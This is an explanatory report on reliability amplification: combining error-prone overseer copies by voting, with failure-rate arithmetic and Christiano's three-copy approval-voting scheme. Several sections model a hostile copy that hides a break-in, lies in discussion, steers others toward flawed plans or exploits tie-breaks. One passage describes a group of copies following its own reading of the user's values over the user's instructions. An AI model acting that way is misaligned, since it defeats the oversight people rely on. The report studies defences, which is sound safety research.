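# Reliability amplification: combining unreliable overseers by voting and cross-checking

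## Trees of consultations and how rare errors add up

Reliability amplification is the problem of combining several copies of an overseer that occasionally fails into a group that fails less often. An overseer is a person or an AI model that answers questions or approves actions. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), posed the problem in 2016 as part of a plan for supervising AI systems on work too large for one person to check. Under that plan, very many copies of one overseer work on a single problem. Even if each copy rarely fails, at least one of them is quite likely to, and one bad answer may ruin the result.

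### From one overseer to a tree

Machine learning needs a training signal, a way to score what a system does. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither method works, such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot take in enough of the material to judge the work, and waiting several years for the results makes learning very slow.

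Christiano addresses this with capability amplification, in which many copies of an agent work together so that the group can do more than a single copy can. They usually do this by splitting the question into smaller ones. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of a person who must defend a collection of servers and routers. The person delegates three smaller tasks, which are to consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Whoever receives the first task can split it again, perhaps by machine, until somebody only has to judge whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The answers then travel back up, and at each level a copy combines the ones it receives.

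A consultation is one question put to one copy, and this report uses it as the unit of work. The number of consultations grows quickly as a tree gets deeper. If every question splits into three subquestions, a tree with two levels takes 4 consultations, one with three levels takes 13, and one with thirteen levels takes 797,161.

Running a tree of that size for every question would take far too much computation, so the plan adds a second step, distillation, which trains one fast model to reproduce what the slow group of copies does. Iterated amplification alternates the two steps. In one version, described by Christiano and colleagues, a person takes a question, puts subquestions to the current model, and combines the subanswers into an answer. A second model learns to imitate the person's part, so the person doesn't have to work through every training example. This imitator and copies of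 the current model then answer a large number of questions together, and the current model trains on the results.

At first, the model answers at random and the person does all the work. The model soon learns to answer the questions that the person can answer alone. With the model's help, the person can then answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns to answer those next. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person.

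Suppose the first model contributes nothing and the person consults three copies of the current model in each round. After one round, the model imitates a single person. After two rounds, it imitates a person with three helpers. After t rounds, it imitates a tree with t levels, which contains (3^t − 1)/2 consultations with the original person.

Christiano had already named the limit of this process in January 2016. He called it HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". A human answers a question with the help of a machine, and the machine answers exactly as that same human would with the help of the same machine. This forms an endless tree in which a person consults copies of themselves, who consult further copies. Nobody can run HCH, but researchers can use it as a precise statement of what a person's considered judgement might mean, and try to approach that ideal through rounds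 of amplification and distillation.

### The arithmetic of rare errors

Let ε be the failure rate, the probability that one consultation gives a bad answer. If failures are independent, n consultations all come out well with probability (1−ε)^n. If one bad answer anywhere spoils the result, the whole fails with probability

1 − (1−ε)^n.

If each of n consultations fails independently with a small probability ε, the probability of at least one failure is close to nε while nε is small, so ten times as many consultations bring ten times the risk. For larger nε, the probability is about 1 − e^(−nε), which levels off just below 1. For an overseer that fails once in a million consultations, which would be a remarkable record for a person, the probability of at least one failure is 0.1% over a thousand consultations, 63% over a million, and 99.995% over ten million.

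Christiano's own worry was about repetition. The textbook chapter *Iterated Amplification* gives the arithmetic for one round: if a model misbehaves 1% of the time and a decision depends on ten of its answers, the decision goes wrong 9.6% of the time. Distillation does nothing to bring this down. A model that imitates the group perfectly also reproduces the group's bad answers at the group's rate, so a single call to the new model carries the risk of the whole tree behind it. The next round then combines several such calls. With ε at one in a million and three copies consulted per round, the failure rate climbs like this:

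| Rounds | Consultations behind one answer | Probability that at least one is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 121 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 29,524 | 2.9% |
| 12 | 265,720 | 23% |
| 13 | 797,161 | 55% |
| 14 | 2,391,484 | 91% |
| 15 | 7,174,453 | 99.9% |

The chance of failure stays small for ten rounds, but five rounds later the system is nearly certain to fail. A more reliable overseer at the start only delays this. An overseer a million times more reliable, failing once in a trillion consultations, delays it by just twelve or thirteen rounds, because the number of consultations triples each round. This is why Christiano expected repeated amplification to push the failure rate towards 1 even if it started exponentially small.

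The same formula determines how reliable each consultation must be. To keep the total failure probability below δ, ε must stay below 1 − (1−δ)^(1/n), which is roughly δ/n. With ten million consultations and a tolerated total failure probability of 1%, ε must stay below about one in a billion.

Errors also add up when language models work through long tasks without any tree of overseers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, point out that a system with a 1% error rate per step, which would be excellent on most benchmarks, should fail after about 100 steps of a million-step task. They draw on earlier tests with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving disks between pegs in which each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The leading models of the time usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell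 to zero with more.

In Christiano and colleagues' 2018 experiments on iterated amplification, errors accumulated much more mildly. They used five toy problems, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. One problem was to apply a given shuffle of 64 items many times and say where an item ends up. The algorithm halves the number of shuffles and queries the model twice, using the first answer in the second question. Because both answers have to be right, accuracy at each depth was slightly lower than the model's accuracy one level down. The model was also always a little less accurate than the group it was imitating. The losses stayed small, and the method learned nearly as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers. But the experiments used shallow trees and problems with one right answer, which are very different from trees of millions of human judgements.

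### How pessimistic the calculation is

A single bad answer often won't spoil the whole result, so assuming that it will is pessimistic. If an overseer wrongly flags one harmless log line, someone loses a few minutes. Meyerson and colleagues concede that large real-world tasks may succeed despite a few errors, but add that some safety-critical systems cannot tolerate any.

How the tolerance arises matters a good deal. Suppose first that only one bad answer in a hundred does any damage, wherever it occurs in the tree. Ten million consultations at ε of one in a million then fail with probability 9.5% instead of nearly 100%. But consultations triple every round, so four or five more rounds cancel this improvement.

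Now suppose that a copy receiving a bad subanswer has some chance of noticing it, and gives a bad answer itself with probability r. Each round then multiplies the failure rate by about 3r and adds ε. If r is above one third, errors still grow without limit. If r is below one third, meaning that copies catch more than two thirds of the bad subanswers they receive, the failure rate settles at ε/(1−3r). With r at one sixth, for example, it never exceeds 2ε, however deep the tree goes.

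Some decompositions have checks of this kind built in. In the shortest-path problem, another of the five toy tasks, the hand-written algorithm tests whether the first step on a proposed route is next to the starting point, and returns a question mark if it is not. No such test is available for a question about economic policy. Christiano recognised that a capability amplification procedure robust enough to keep its own failure rate down would also solve the problem, but he thought designing one was strictly harder than solving reliability separately, so he preferred to split the problem in two.

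The other shaky assumption is that errors are independent. Under that assumption, *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) calculates that a list of ten items, each correct with probability 0.9, has a 35% chance of being entirely correct. But the paper warns that language models' errors cluster, since a model that misreads a constraint early on tends to get everything that depends on it wrong. It treats the formula as an aid to intuition rather than a precise bound.

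For accumulation, though, clumping is mostly good news. Whatever the dependence between failures, the probability of at least one bad answer cannot exceed nε, and if every failure fell in the same few runs it would be only ε. (Clumping among copies that vote on the same question is another matter, since copies that err together can outvote the rest.)

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, prove a bound for chains of reasoning in which a check accepts or rejects each step. If each accepted step that follows a correct history is wrong with probability at most α, then all N steps are correct with probability at least (1−α)^N, excluding runs that stop because no candidate passes the check. The steps do not need to be independent. The bound is exact for processes in which errors are irreversible. Liu and colleagues call it a worst-case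 guarantee and note that a system able to repair its mistakes may get by with less precise steps. The formula is therefore suitable for planning when repair cannot be relied on, but it is probably too pessimistic for systems that can reliably repair their errors.

### What reliability amplification asks for

Christiano separates three aims. Capability amplification has copies of an agent work together so that the group can do more than a single copy can. Reliability amplification combines copies so that the group fails less often than a single copy does. Security amplification makes it harder to find inputs on which an agent fails consistently.

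Christiano illustrates the second with a person who, on one day in a million, feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. If a million such people work on the same day, at least one of them will probably have the urge. The aim is to organise copies of this person into a group that turns destructive only one day in a billion.

The formal version, which Christiano describes as crude, uses policies, which are rules that give an output for every input. Drawing one copy of the overseer amounts to drawing a policy at random from some distribution A. A benign policy is, roughly, one that never works against the people it serves, though it may be incompetent. Christiano calls A ε-close to benign if it is within total variation distance ε of some distribution that contains only benign policies. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give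 to the same event. For instance, if the benign distribution gives sabotage zero probability, A can give it at most ε.

This can be pictured as a mixture in which the draw produces a benign policy with probability 1−ε and an adversarial one with probability ε. The two descriptions agree because distributions at distance ε share 1−ε of their probability, and the shared part contains only benign policies. The remainder is unconstrained, so a cautious analysis treats it as adversarial.

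This also makes the spoiling assumption reasonable in Christiano's setting. A hostile copy reading log files would skip the one line that records the break-in, whereas a careless copy would miss a random line, which is probably unimportant.

The task is to take a distribution A that is ε-close to benign, with ε already small, and build a distribution A⁺ that is δ-close to a benign policy of similar capability, with δ much smaller than ε. The builder may use any number of copies of A and any other tools, within a time limit such as a day. The benign policy must have similar capability because a system that refuses every question is perfectly benign but useless.

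The definition also assumes that the randomness comes from which copy is drawn, not from which question is asked, because a benign policy must be benign on every input. A question that makes every copy fail is therefore outside the definition and needs a different remedy.

Christiano posted the idea on 20 October 2016, less than three weeks after the post on capability amplification. The AI Alignment Forum, a website for research discussion, republished it in early 2019 in a series called Iterated Amplification. People have since used the name "reliability amplification" for both the problem just described and methods of solving it. *Iterated Amplification*, for example, lists redundant systems, majority voting and error checking under that name. Christiano's post proposes one method, in which three copies discuss a decision, each propose an action, and vote.

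## Christiano's proposal: three copies discuss, propose and vote

Christiano's method handles one decision at a time. It begins with three copies, A, B and C, each a separate draw from the same distribution, so a copy that goes wrong by chance will usually have two sound companions. The copies then go through four steps:

1. They talk the problem over for a while.
2. Each copy proposes an action.
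3. Each copy votes on the three proposals by approval voting, in which a voter may approve any number of options.
4. The group takes the proposal with the most approvals. If several proposals tie for first place, it picks one of them at random.

Suppose three copies of a network administrator have to deal with a suspicious login. A proposes resetting the account's password. B proposes blocking the account until somebody has phoned its owner. C has gone bad and proposes ignoring the login. A and B each approve both sensible proposals, while C approves only its own. Resetting and blocking get two approvals each and ignoring gets one, so the group picks at random between resetting and blocking.

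If each copy had only one vote, each might well have voted for its own proposal, and C would then have won the three-way tie a third of the time. Approval voting lets A vote for both its own proposal and B's.

### Counting the bad copies

With a failure rate of ε, all three copies are good with probability (1−ε)³. Christiano takes it as clear that the group then chooses a good action. But in another essay, *universality and security amplification*, he warns that a group can stop cooperating with its user even though every member cooperates. For instance, the group might ask one copy what the user wants and another which behaviour best serves those wishes. Both questions seem harmless, but the group may then pursue its own reading of the user's values instead of following the user's instructions. This is probably less likely when three copies discuss one decision than in a tree of thousands.

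Two or more copies are bad with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 3ε². The group probably fails in that case, but Christiano ignores it because it is so rare. If ε is one in a million, it happens about three times in a trillion. In *universality and security amplification*, he also thinks the problem is probably solvable because even a large group is very unlikely to have more than one bad member. This stops being true if the group is large enough. At that ε, a group of a thousand copies has two or more bad members about once in two million draws, but a group of a million copies has them 26% of the time.

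That leaves the case of exactly one bad copy, which has probability 3ε(1−ε)², or about 3ε. A group of three is three times as likely as a single copy to include somebody bad, so the method has to make up that factor before it gains anything. Let q be the probability that the bad proposal wins when one copy is bad. Then the group's failure rate is about

3εq + 3ε².

If the group picked one of the three proposals at random, q would be 1/3 and the first term would equal ε, the failure rate of a single copy. Any q below 1/3 is an improvement. The table counts every case with two or more bad copies as a failure.

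| Probability q that a lone bad copy wins | Group failure rate if ε is 1% | Group failure rate if ε is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (random pick) | 1.01% | 1 in a million |
| 0.1 | 0.32% | 3 in 10 million |
| 0.01 | 0.06% | 3 in 100 million |
| 0 | 0.03% | 3 in a trillion |

At q = 0.1, the group fails about a third as often as one copy. At q = 0.01, it fails about 3% as often if ε is tiny, but about 6% as often if ε is 1%, because groups with two bad copies then cause half of the failures. Once q falls below ε, getting better at recognizing bad proposals hardly helps.

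q must be about 1 in 3,000 for a single vote among three copies to reduce bad days from one in a million to one in a billion, the figures in Christiano's illustration.

The alternative is to repeat the procedure. Three groups of three can each choose a proposal, then discuss the three chosen proposals and vote again, and so on. If q stays the same at every level, each level multiplies the failure rate by about 3q. A thousandfold improvement then takes two levels and 9 copies at q = 0.01, or six levels and 729 copies at q = 0.1. At q = 0.3, which is only slightly better than a random pick, it takes 66 levels and more than 10³¹ copies. Christiano says that any non-negligible advantage in recognising good actions gives a non-negligible reduction in errors, and that repetition can potentially make the reduction large, but when the advantage is small, this takes too many copies to be practical.

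### How well the copies have to judge

The value of q depends on how well the good copies judge each other's proposals. Let g be the probability that a good copy approves the other good copy's proposal, and b the probability that it approves the bad one. Assume that these judgements are independent, that every copy approves its own proposal, and that the bad copy approves nothing else. Then

q = b² + 2b(1−b)(1 − g + g²/3) + (1−b)²(1−g)²/3.

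The first term covers the case where both good copies approve the bad proposal, which then has three approvals and wins outright. In the second, one good copy approves it, so it has two approvals and wins or ties with any good proposal that also has two. In the third, neither approves it, and it can win only if all three proposals have one approval each.

| Approval of good proposals (g) | Approval of bad proposals (b) | q | Group failure rate, for small ε |
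|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.33 | 1.0ε |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 3.0ε |
| 60% | 40% | 0.43 | 1.3ε |
| 80% | 20% | 0.18 | 0.54ε |
| 90% | 10% | 0.08 | 0.24ε |
| 99% | 1% | 0.007 | 0.02ε |

If the good copies approve every proposal, the bad copy's proposal wins by one vote, because the bad copy approves only its own. Even good copies that judge correctly 60% of the time do worse than picking a proposal at random. This is because a mistaken approval can change the outcome more than a correct one. When each proposal has only its author's approval, the bad one wins a third of the time. One correct approval from a good copy lowers that chance to 0, while one mistaken approval raises it to 1, which is twice as large a change.

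A good copy should therefore assume that one of the other two copies is bad, and approve another copy's proposal only if, on that assumption, it is at least about twice as likely to be good as bad. The copies lose little by always assuming this, because if none of them is bad, any of the three proposals will do.

A group of three that includes a hostile voter needs more reliable voters than results about large electorates suggest. Condorcet's jury theorem states that a majority of independent voters becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows, if each is right more often than wrong. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) cites an extension to approval voting, which requires only that voters are more likely to approve the correct option than any incorrect one. Approval rates of 60% for the correct option and 40% for incorrect ones meet that condition, but they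 aren't good enough for the group of three.

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker et al., 2025) tested a procedure close to Christiano's, although none of the agents was hostile. Three language-model agents, all running the same version of Meta's Llama 3, discussed a question and then chose an answer under one of seven decision rules. Approval voting was the only rule that often produced no decision. It failed in 59% of cases, because the agents often approved everything and the answers tied. The agents then had to discuss and vote again, up to a limit of five turns. Christiano's random pick would have broken every tie, but a random pick among three answers makes no use of the agents' judgement.

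This agreeableness lowered accuracy on some tests. With the smaller of two Llama models, approval voting scored 43.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 53.3% when each agent had one vote and 44.8% when the same model answered alone. On StrategyQA, a test of multi-step reasoning, the two voting rules did equally well.

Kaesberg and colleagues also planted wrong answers to see whether the agents would object, and the agents did 75% of the time. If that means b is 25%, and if the good copies always approved each other's proposals, q would be 0.19 and the group would fail a little over half as often as one copy. This is only a rough guide. The wrong answers came from a different, fairly small model that wasn't trying to fool anybody, whereas a hostile copy would be. But today's models are far more capable than Llama 3 and might well be better judges.

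The simplest remedy for voters who agree too readily is a rule that forces them to choose between answers. Kaesberg and colleagues also tried ranked voting, in which each agent orders all the answers, and cumulative voting, in which each agent divides up to 25 points among them. Agents usually reached a decision with both methods. Neither method has been shown to stop a hostile copy's proposal from winning, and such a copy could rank its own proposal first or give it all 25 points.

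### When many answers are acceptable

Engineers protect computers against faults by computing a result three times and taking the majority answer. This triples the computation and lowers the failure rate from ε to about 3ε². It works because the calculation has one right answer, which every machine that runs correctly produces.

*Iterated Amplification* applies the same idea to medicine. Three instances of a language model each propose a diagnosis for the same patient, and a diagnosis counts as more reliable if at least two of them agree on it. Sound instances can often agree because a set of symptoms usually has few plausible explanations. But if three sound administrators each write a security plan, no two plans will be identical, even if all three would work, so a program that counted identical plans would give each one a single vote.

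Christiano gives an example of how serious this can be. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and 1 bad one, and each copy picks one of the 100 at random. A single copy fails 1% of the time. Three copies give three different answers 97% of the time, so there is usually no majority. When at least two copies match, their shared answer is equally likely to be any of the 100, so it is still the bad one 1% of the time.

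Adding more copies doesn't help. With ten thousand copies, each answer, including the bad one, gets about a hundred votes, and chance determines which comes first. If the good copies can't agree on an answer, the votes don't distinguish the bad answer from the others, and the failure rate stays at 1%. If there were one right answer that each copy found 99% of the time, a majority vote among three copies would cut failures to 0.03%.

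Counting identical answers can even make matters worse. Suppose there are 990 good answers that each come up 0.1% of the time, while the bad answer still comes up 1% of the time. With ten thousand copies, the bad answer gets about 100 votes and each good answer gets about 10. The bad answer wins almost every time, although about 99% of the copies voted for a good one.

The copies can avoid this problem in two ways. One is to hold an approval vote, in which they judge answers instead of checking whether they match. A copy can see that B's plan is acceptable without having thought of it. If good copies reliably approve all 99 good answers and reject the bad one, the number of good answers no longer matters.

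The other is to settle on a single answer through discussion. In the simplest case, where each good copy can list all the good answers, the copies could agree to take the first in alphabetical order. They would then all give the same answer, and an ordinary majority vote would work. To agree on a security plan, they would have to negotiate.

How well language models negotiate seems to depend on how capable they are. *L-MAD* (2026), which compared ways to organise debates between models about legal questions, found that models with at least 30 billion parameters generally did better when they had to negotiate a shared conclusion than when they voted, while models with 8 billion parameters did significantly better when they voted. When the smaller models had to reach a consensus, they often adopted the first or dominant line of reasoning even if it was badly flawed, so a bad copy could mislead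 the others by speaking first.

### Sequences of actions

Most work takes more than one action. Holding a new vote before each action fails if the best way to do the work is to form a plan and follow it.

Suppose the three administrators are reorganising a company's network. A wants to put every server behind a single gateway, B wants to divide the network into isolated zones, and C wants to move everything to an outside provider. Each proposes a first step that makes sense only as the start of its own plan. The group votes for A's first step, and A is now the only copy that knows the rest of the plan. B and C can obstruct the next step or go along with it, but they can't continue the plan without A. If A then fails, the group is in the same position as if it had relied on one copy from the start.

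A bad copy can exploit this by proposing a harmless first step, which the good copies have no reason to reject. Its proposal wins about one time in three, and afterwards it is the only copy that knows the plan. The group's failure rate then returns to about 3ε × 1/3 = ε, even if the good copies would have recognised any openly bad proposal.

To prevent this, Christiano wants the copies to share whatever they need for the later steps. For any private state one copy could build up, such as a plan or a half-finished argument, the copies must be able to build a "consensus" state together that serves the same purpose. If one copy fails, the others continue from the consensus state. He would also accept a weaker condition, in which only pairs of copies can build such a state, as long as the third copy can arbitrate between them if one of them later fails.

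A natural candidate is a written plan that the copies draft together and consult before each step. It would have to include each decision and the reasons for it, because B and C need the reasons to judge whether A's next step still fits. The copies could also vote on the plan before starting. That vote would be one of the most important, since a flaw in the plan would mislead all three copies at every later step.

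Some knowledge is hard to write down. *universality and security amplification* gives the example of a person who has learned to translate by seeing many pairs of English and French sentences, and who may have no access to what they have learned except by translating. Christiano uses the example to show that some tasks can't be split into parts, but it also applies to shared plans, because such a skill can't be written into a plan that depends on it. Unlike three strangers, three copies of one agent have the same training and therefore the same unspoken skills, so their plan only has to record what each copy has worked out since the task began.

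### Balanced abilities

Christiano's analysis assumes that the bad copy is about as capable as the good ones, and he thinks any method of this kind probably needs to assume this too. As an extreme case, he imagines a draw that gives a malicious superintelligence with probability ε and a friendly human otherwise. In a discussion with two humans, the superintelligence would probably have far more influence on the outcome than either human, even when it was wrong.

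Careful voting doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the two good copies reject every proposal the bad copy makes and approve both of their own. Those two proposals get two approvals each, and the bad copy can break the tie. It will approve the one more likely to go wrong.

This does more damage if the bad copy notices flaws that the good copies miss. If each of the two good proposals independently has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, a random pick between them is flawed 10% of the time. A bad copy that sees the flaws can pick a flawed proposal whenever there is one, which is 19% of the time. It may also be able to use the discussion to suggest ideas that lead the good copies to propose flawed actions. If it always succeeded, the group would fail whenever it contained a bad copy, which is about three times as often as a single copy fails.

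A bad copy of ordinary ability has much less power. It sees roughly the same flaws as the good copies do, so they can counteract its vote by preferring the better of the two proposals. This is probably the usual case when all three copies come from the same trained model. Even then, the bad copy has an advantage in the discussion because only it is willing to lie.

### Less time to think

In Christiano's scheme, each copy has to explain its proposal, criticise the other two and vote, which leaves it less time to work out what to do. If the copies have an eight-hour day and spend two hours on discussion, each has six hours left. A computer that repeats a calculation three times has no such overhead. Christiano was unsure whether anything could make up for the lost time.

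The extra work can be considerable. In experiments by Kaesberg and colleagues, agents using voting rules took an average of 3.38 rounds to decide, partly because they could not vote until they had talked for three turns. With three agents, that is about ten messages, compared with one from a model working alone. More rounds of discussion also slightly lowered accuracy.

Less thinking time may make each copy fail more often. If it multiplies the failure rate by k, the group fails with probability about 3kεq, which is still lower than the failure rate of a single copy with the full thinking time if k is below 1/(3q). If q is 0.1, the copies could fail three times as often and the vote would still be worthwhile, but if q is 0.3, an 11% increase in their failure rate would cancel the gain. The copies may also produce less capable work, and capability amplification would then have to make up the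 difference.

### The version in code

In 2016, Christiano added the approval-voting scheme to his code for ALBA, a proposed method for training an AI system to act as its overseer intends. The code first applies the vote to an agent, then builds an HCH-style tree of consultations from the more reliable agent that results. This let him move one problem on the project's list of known faults from "will fail" to "needs improvement".

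The code has never measured q or any other error rate. In the README (introductory file) of his *alba* project, Christiano describes the system as theoretical and explains that he wrote the program to make the proposal precise. The program uses simple stand-ins for powerful learning algorithms. He also warns that ALBA has several "deal-breaking problems" and would definitely not be aligned if used with powerful AI. One version works without a real learning algorithm by memorising each answer a person gives and asking the person again in each new situation.

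## Votes on a single question: error rates and numbers of consultations

Christiano's three copies have to judge each other's proposals because a good action can take many forms. Voting is much easier to analyse when a question has one right answer, such as whether a log file records a break-in. The copies can then vote directly on the answer and adopt the one the majority chooses.

The error rate is easy to calculate if each copy errs independently with the same probability ε and there is only one wrong answer. Assuming a single wrong answer is cautious, because all the copies that err then give the same answer. *Self-Adapting Reliability in Distributed Software Systems* (Brun, Bang and colleagues, 2015), which studies computations spread over many unreliable machines, treats two possible answers, one right and one wrong, as the worst case for this reason. Assuming independence is optimistic,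 since copies of one overseer tend to make the same mistakes.

### Majority votes

A majority of three copies is wrong if two or three of them err. Exactly two err with probability 3ε²(1−ε), because there are three ways to choose which two, and all three err with probability ε³. The total is 3ε² − 2ε³, as with bad copies in Christiano's group. If ε is 1%, this is 0.0298%, or about one error in 3,400 questions.

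The same counting works for any odd number n of copies. Let C(n, j) be the number of ways to choose j copies out of n. The probability that exactly j copies err is C(n, j) ε^j (1−ε)^(n−j), and the majority is wrong if j is at least (n+1)/2, so the error rate is

Σ C(n, j) ε^j (1−ε)^(n−j), summed over j from (n+1)/2 to n.

When ε is small, the first term dominates, and it is roughly 3ε² for three copies, 10ε³ for five and 35ε⁴ for seven. At ε = 1%, five copies are wrong about once in 100,000 questions and seven about 3 times in 10 million. At this ε, each extra pair of copies cuts the error rate by a factor of about 30.

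Voting reduces the error rate by a much smaller factor when the voters are less accurate. Three votes cut the error rate of a reader who is right 80% of the time from 20% to 10.4%, whereas they cut that of a 99% accurate overseer 34-fold. Gottlieb and Hussain (2015), in *Voting for Image Scoring and Assessment (VISA)*, calculate that the gain in percentage points from using three readers of medical images instead of one is largest when readers are right 70% to 80% of the time, at 8 to 10 points. But the ratio of the error rates matters more when many answers feed into one result.

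### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the general result in 1785. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) states it for independent voters who choose between two answers and are each right with probability p = 1−ε. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below it. If p is exactly one half, the majority is right half the time, whatever the size of the group.

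To see why one half is the dividing line, suppose two voters join a group of n. They can change the outcome only if the first n votes put one side ahead by a single vote and both newcomers vote for the other side. Subtracting the cases in which they turn a right majority into a wrong one from the cases in which they do the opposite gives the gain in accuracy:

C(n, (n−1)/2) × (p(1−p))^((n+1)/2) × (2p−1).

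Only the last factor can be negative, and it is negative exactly when p is below one half. The limit follows from the law of large numbers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains. In a very large group, the share of correct votes is almost certainly close to p, so the majority is almost certainly correct if p is above one half.

Adding voters can improve accuracy quickly. Grofman and colleagues calculate that if each voter is right 80% of the time, a majority vote among 13 is right more than 99% of the time. Accuracy falls equally fast when each voter is right less than half the time. If each copy is right 40% of the time, a majority vote among three copies is right 35% of the time, and one among 101 copies is right only about 2% of the time.

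The theorem applies to the accuracy of the copies on the specific question being voted on. An overseer that is right 99% of the time overall may be right only 40% of the time on some difficult question, and a single consultation on that question is more likely to be right than any vote.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. Suppose each copy gives the right answer with probability 40% and each of six wrong answers with probability 10%. The right answer will usually come first if enough copies vote. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) bounds the error rate in such cases by (M−1)e^(−nθ²/2), where n is the number of votes, M is the number of possible answers, and θ is the gap in probability between the right answer and its closest rival. Here M is 7 and θ is 0.3, so 200 votes are enough to keep the error rate below 0.1%.

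### Stopping early

If the first two of three copies agree, the third cannot change the result. The group can therefore ask two copies and consult a third only if they differ. With two possible answers, this always gives the same verdict as three votes. If each copy errs independently with probability ε, two copies differ with probability 2ε(1−ε). This is 1.98% at ε = 1%, so the average number of consultations is 2.02 instead of 3.

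Gottlieb and Hussain took this rule from COSMOS, an operating system for spacecraft computers, and proposed it for clinical trials in which doctors score inflammation of the colon from videos. *The 2 + 1 paradigm* describes its use in several large trials of treatments for ulcerative colitis. The doctor who examined the patient gives one score and an independent specialist gives another. If the scores differ, a second specialist scores the video without knowing the first two scores.

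The saving is smaller there because the readers often disagree. When Gottlieb and Hussain had ten pairs of experts score 30 videos, the two experts in a pair gave different scores about 40% of the time. At that rate, each video takes about 2.4 readings on average. The scale also has more than two values, so three readers can give three different scores. Gottlieb and Hussain would flag such a case for investigation and use the middle score if a decision is urgent.

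Larger votes can stop early too. A vote of five can end as soon as three copies agree, which takes 3.03 consultations on average at ε = 1%. A vote of seven can end when four agree, which takes 4.04 on average. Stopping early in this way doesn't change the error rates.

### Voting until one answer is far enough ahead

Stopping early skips votes that cannot change the result, but the group can do better by also choosing when to ask for more. Three copies at ε = 1% split two to one on 2.97% of questions. After a split, the majority is wrong 1% of the time, as often as a single copy, because two opposing votes cancel out and leave one. When all three agree, they are wrong only about once in 970,000 questions. Nearly all of the 0.03% error rate therefore comes from split votes, so extra consultations reduce errors most when the copies disagree.

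Bayes' rule, which says how evidence changes the odds of a claim, shows how much a vote is worth. If the two answers are equally likely at first, each vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by p/(1−p), and each vote against it divides them by the same amount. After a votes for and b against, the odds are

(p/(1−p))^(a−b).

Only the lead, a−b, matters. A result of 53 to 50 is as trustworthy as one of 3 to 0, although a lead of three out of 103 looks much weaker. (If the copies were really right 99% of the time, though, a result of 53 to 50 would almost never happen, so anyone who saw one should doubt the assumptions.)

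This suggests the simple rule of consulting more copies until one answer leads every other by k votes. The rule is called first-to-ahead-by-k voting, though Brun and colleagues call it iterative redundancy. Meyerson and colleagues later used it with language models, most notably in a task of more than a million steps.

The error rate follows from a problem in probability called the gambler's ruin. Two gamblers start with k coins each, and the loser of each round gives the winner one coin until one of them has none left. Here, one gambler wins a round when a copy answers correctly, and the other wins when a copy answers incorrectly. The game ends when one answer is k votes ahead.

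Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The result is a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it is also the odds that the right answer wins. The error rate is therefore

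1 / (1 + (p/(1−p))^k).

The average cost takes one more step. Each vote adds one to the right answer's lead with probability p and subtracts one with probability 1−p, so it adds 2p−1 on average. The final lead is k if the right answer wins, which it nearly always does if the error rate is low. The average number of votes is therefore about

k / (2p−1).

With p = 99% and k = 3, the rule makes about one error in a million and uses an average of 3.06 consultations. It ends after three votes on 97% of questions, and fewer than one question in a thousand takes more than five. The table compares the rule with majority votes at the same accuracy.

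| Rule, with ε = 1% | Error rate | Average consultations |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| Majority of three, stopping early | 1 in 3,400 | 2.02 |
| Lead of two | 1 in 9,800 | 2.04 |
| Majority of five, stopping early | 1 in 100,000 | 3.03 |
| Lead of three | 1 in 970,000 | 3.06 |
| Majority of seven, stopping early | 1 in 2.9 million | 4.04 |
| Lead of four | 1 in 96 million | 4.08 |

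A lead of three costs only 1% more than a majority of five that stops early, but makes about a tenth as many errors.

The gap in cost is larger for less reliable voters. Brun and colleagues consider machines that are right 70% of the time. A majority vote of 19 raises this to 97%. Stopping early brings the average cost down to 14.2 machines, and voting until one answer is far enough ahead brings it down to 9.4. (Their worked example uses a lead of five, but the figure of 9.4 fits a lead of four, which gives the same 97%. A lead of five gives 98.6% and costs about 12.)

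Votes can be collected in batches. Brun and colleagues send k requests at once and, if the answers disagree, send only as many more as the leading answer would need to win if it received every new vote. This wastes no consultations, because the vote could not have ended with fewer. It takes longer than asking everyone at once, since some questions need several rounds.

The rule doesn't require knowing p, and it automatically collects more votes when the copies disagree more. But the error rate for a given k depends on p, so guaranteeing a particular error rate requires at least a lower bound on the copies' accuracy.

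### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald had developed a more general version of this rule by the 1940s and described it at length in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). His sequential probability ratio test decides between two hypotheses by collecting observations one at a time. After each observation, it updates the ratio between the probabilities of the data under the two hypotheses, and it stops when the ratio is high enough to accept one hypothesis or low enough to accept the other.

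For votes between two answers, the ratio is (p/(1−p)) raised to the power of the lead, so stopping at a chosen ratio is the same as stopping at a chosen lead. This makes first-to-ahead-by-k voting a special case of Wald's test. At p = 99%, an error limit of one in a million corresponds to a lead of 3.007. Leads are whole numbers, so a lead of three gives an error rate slightly above the limit, and a lead of four gives one far below it.

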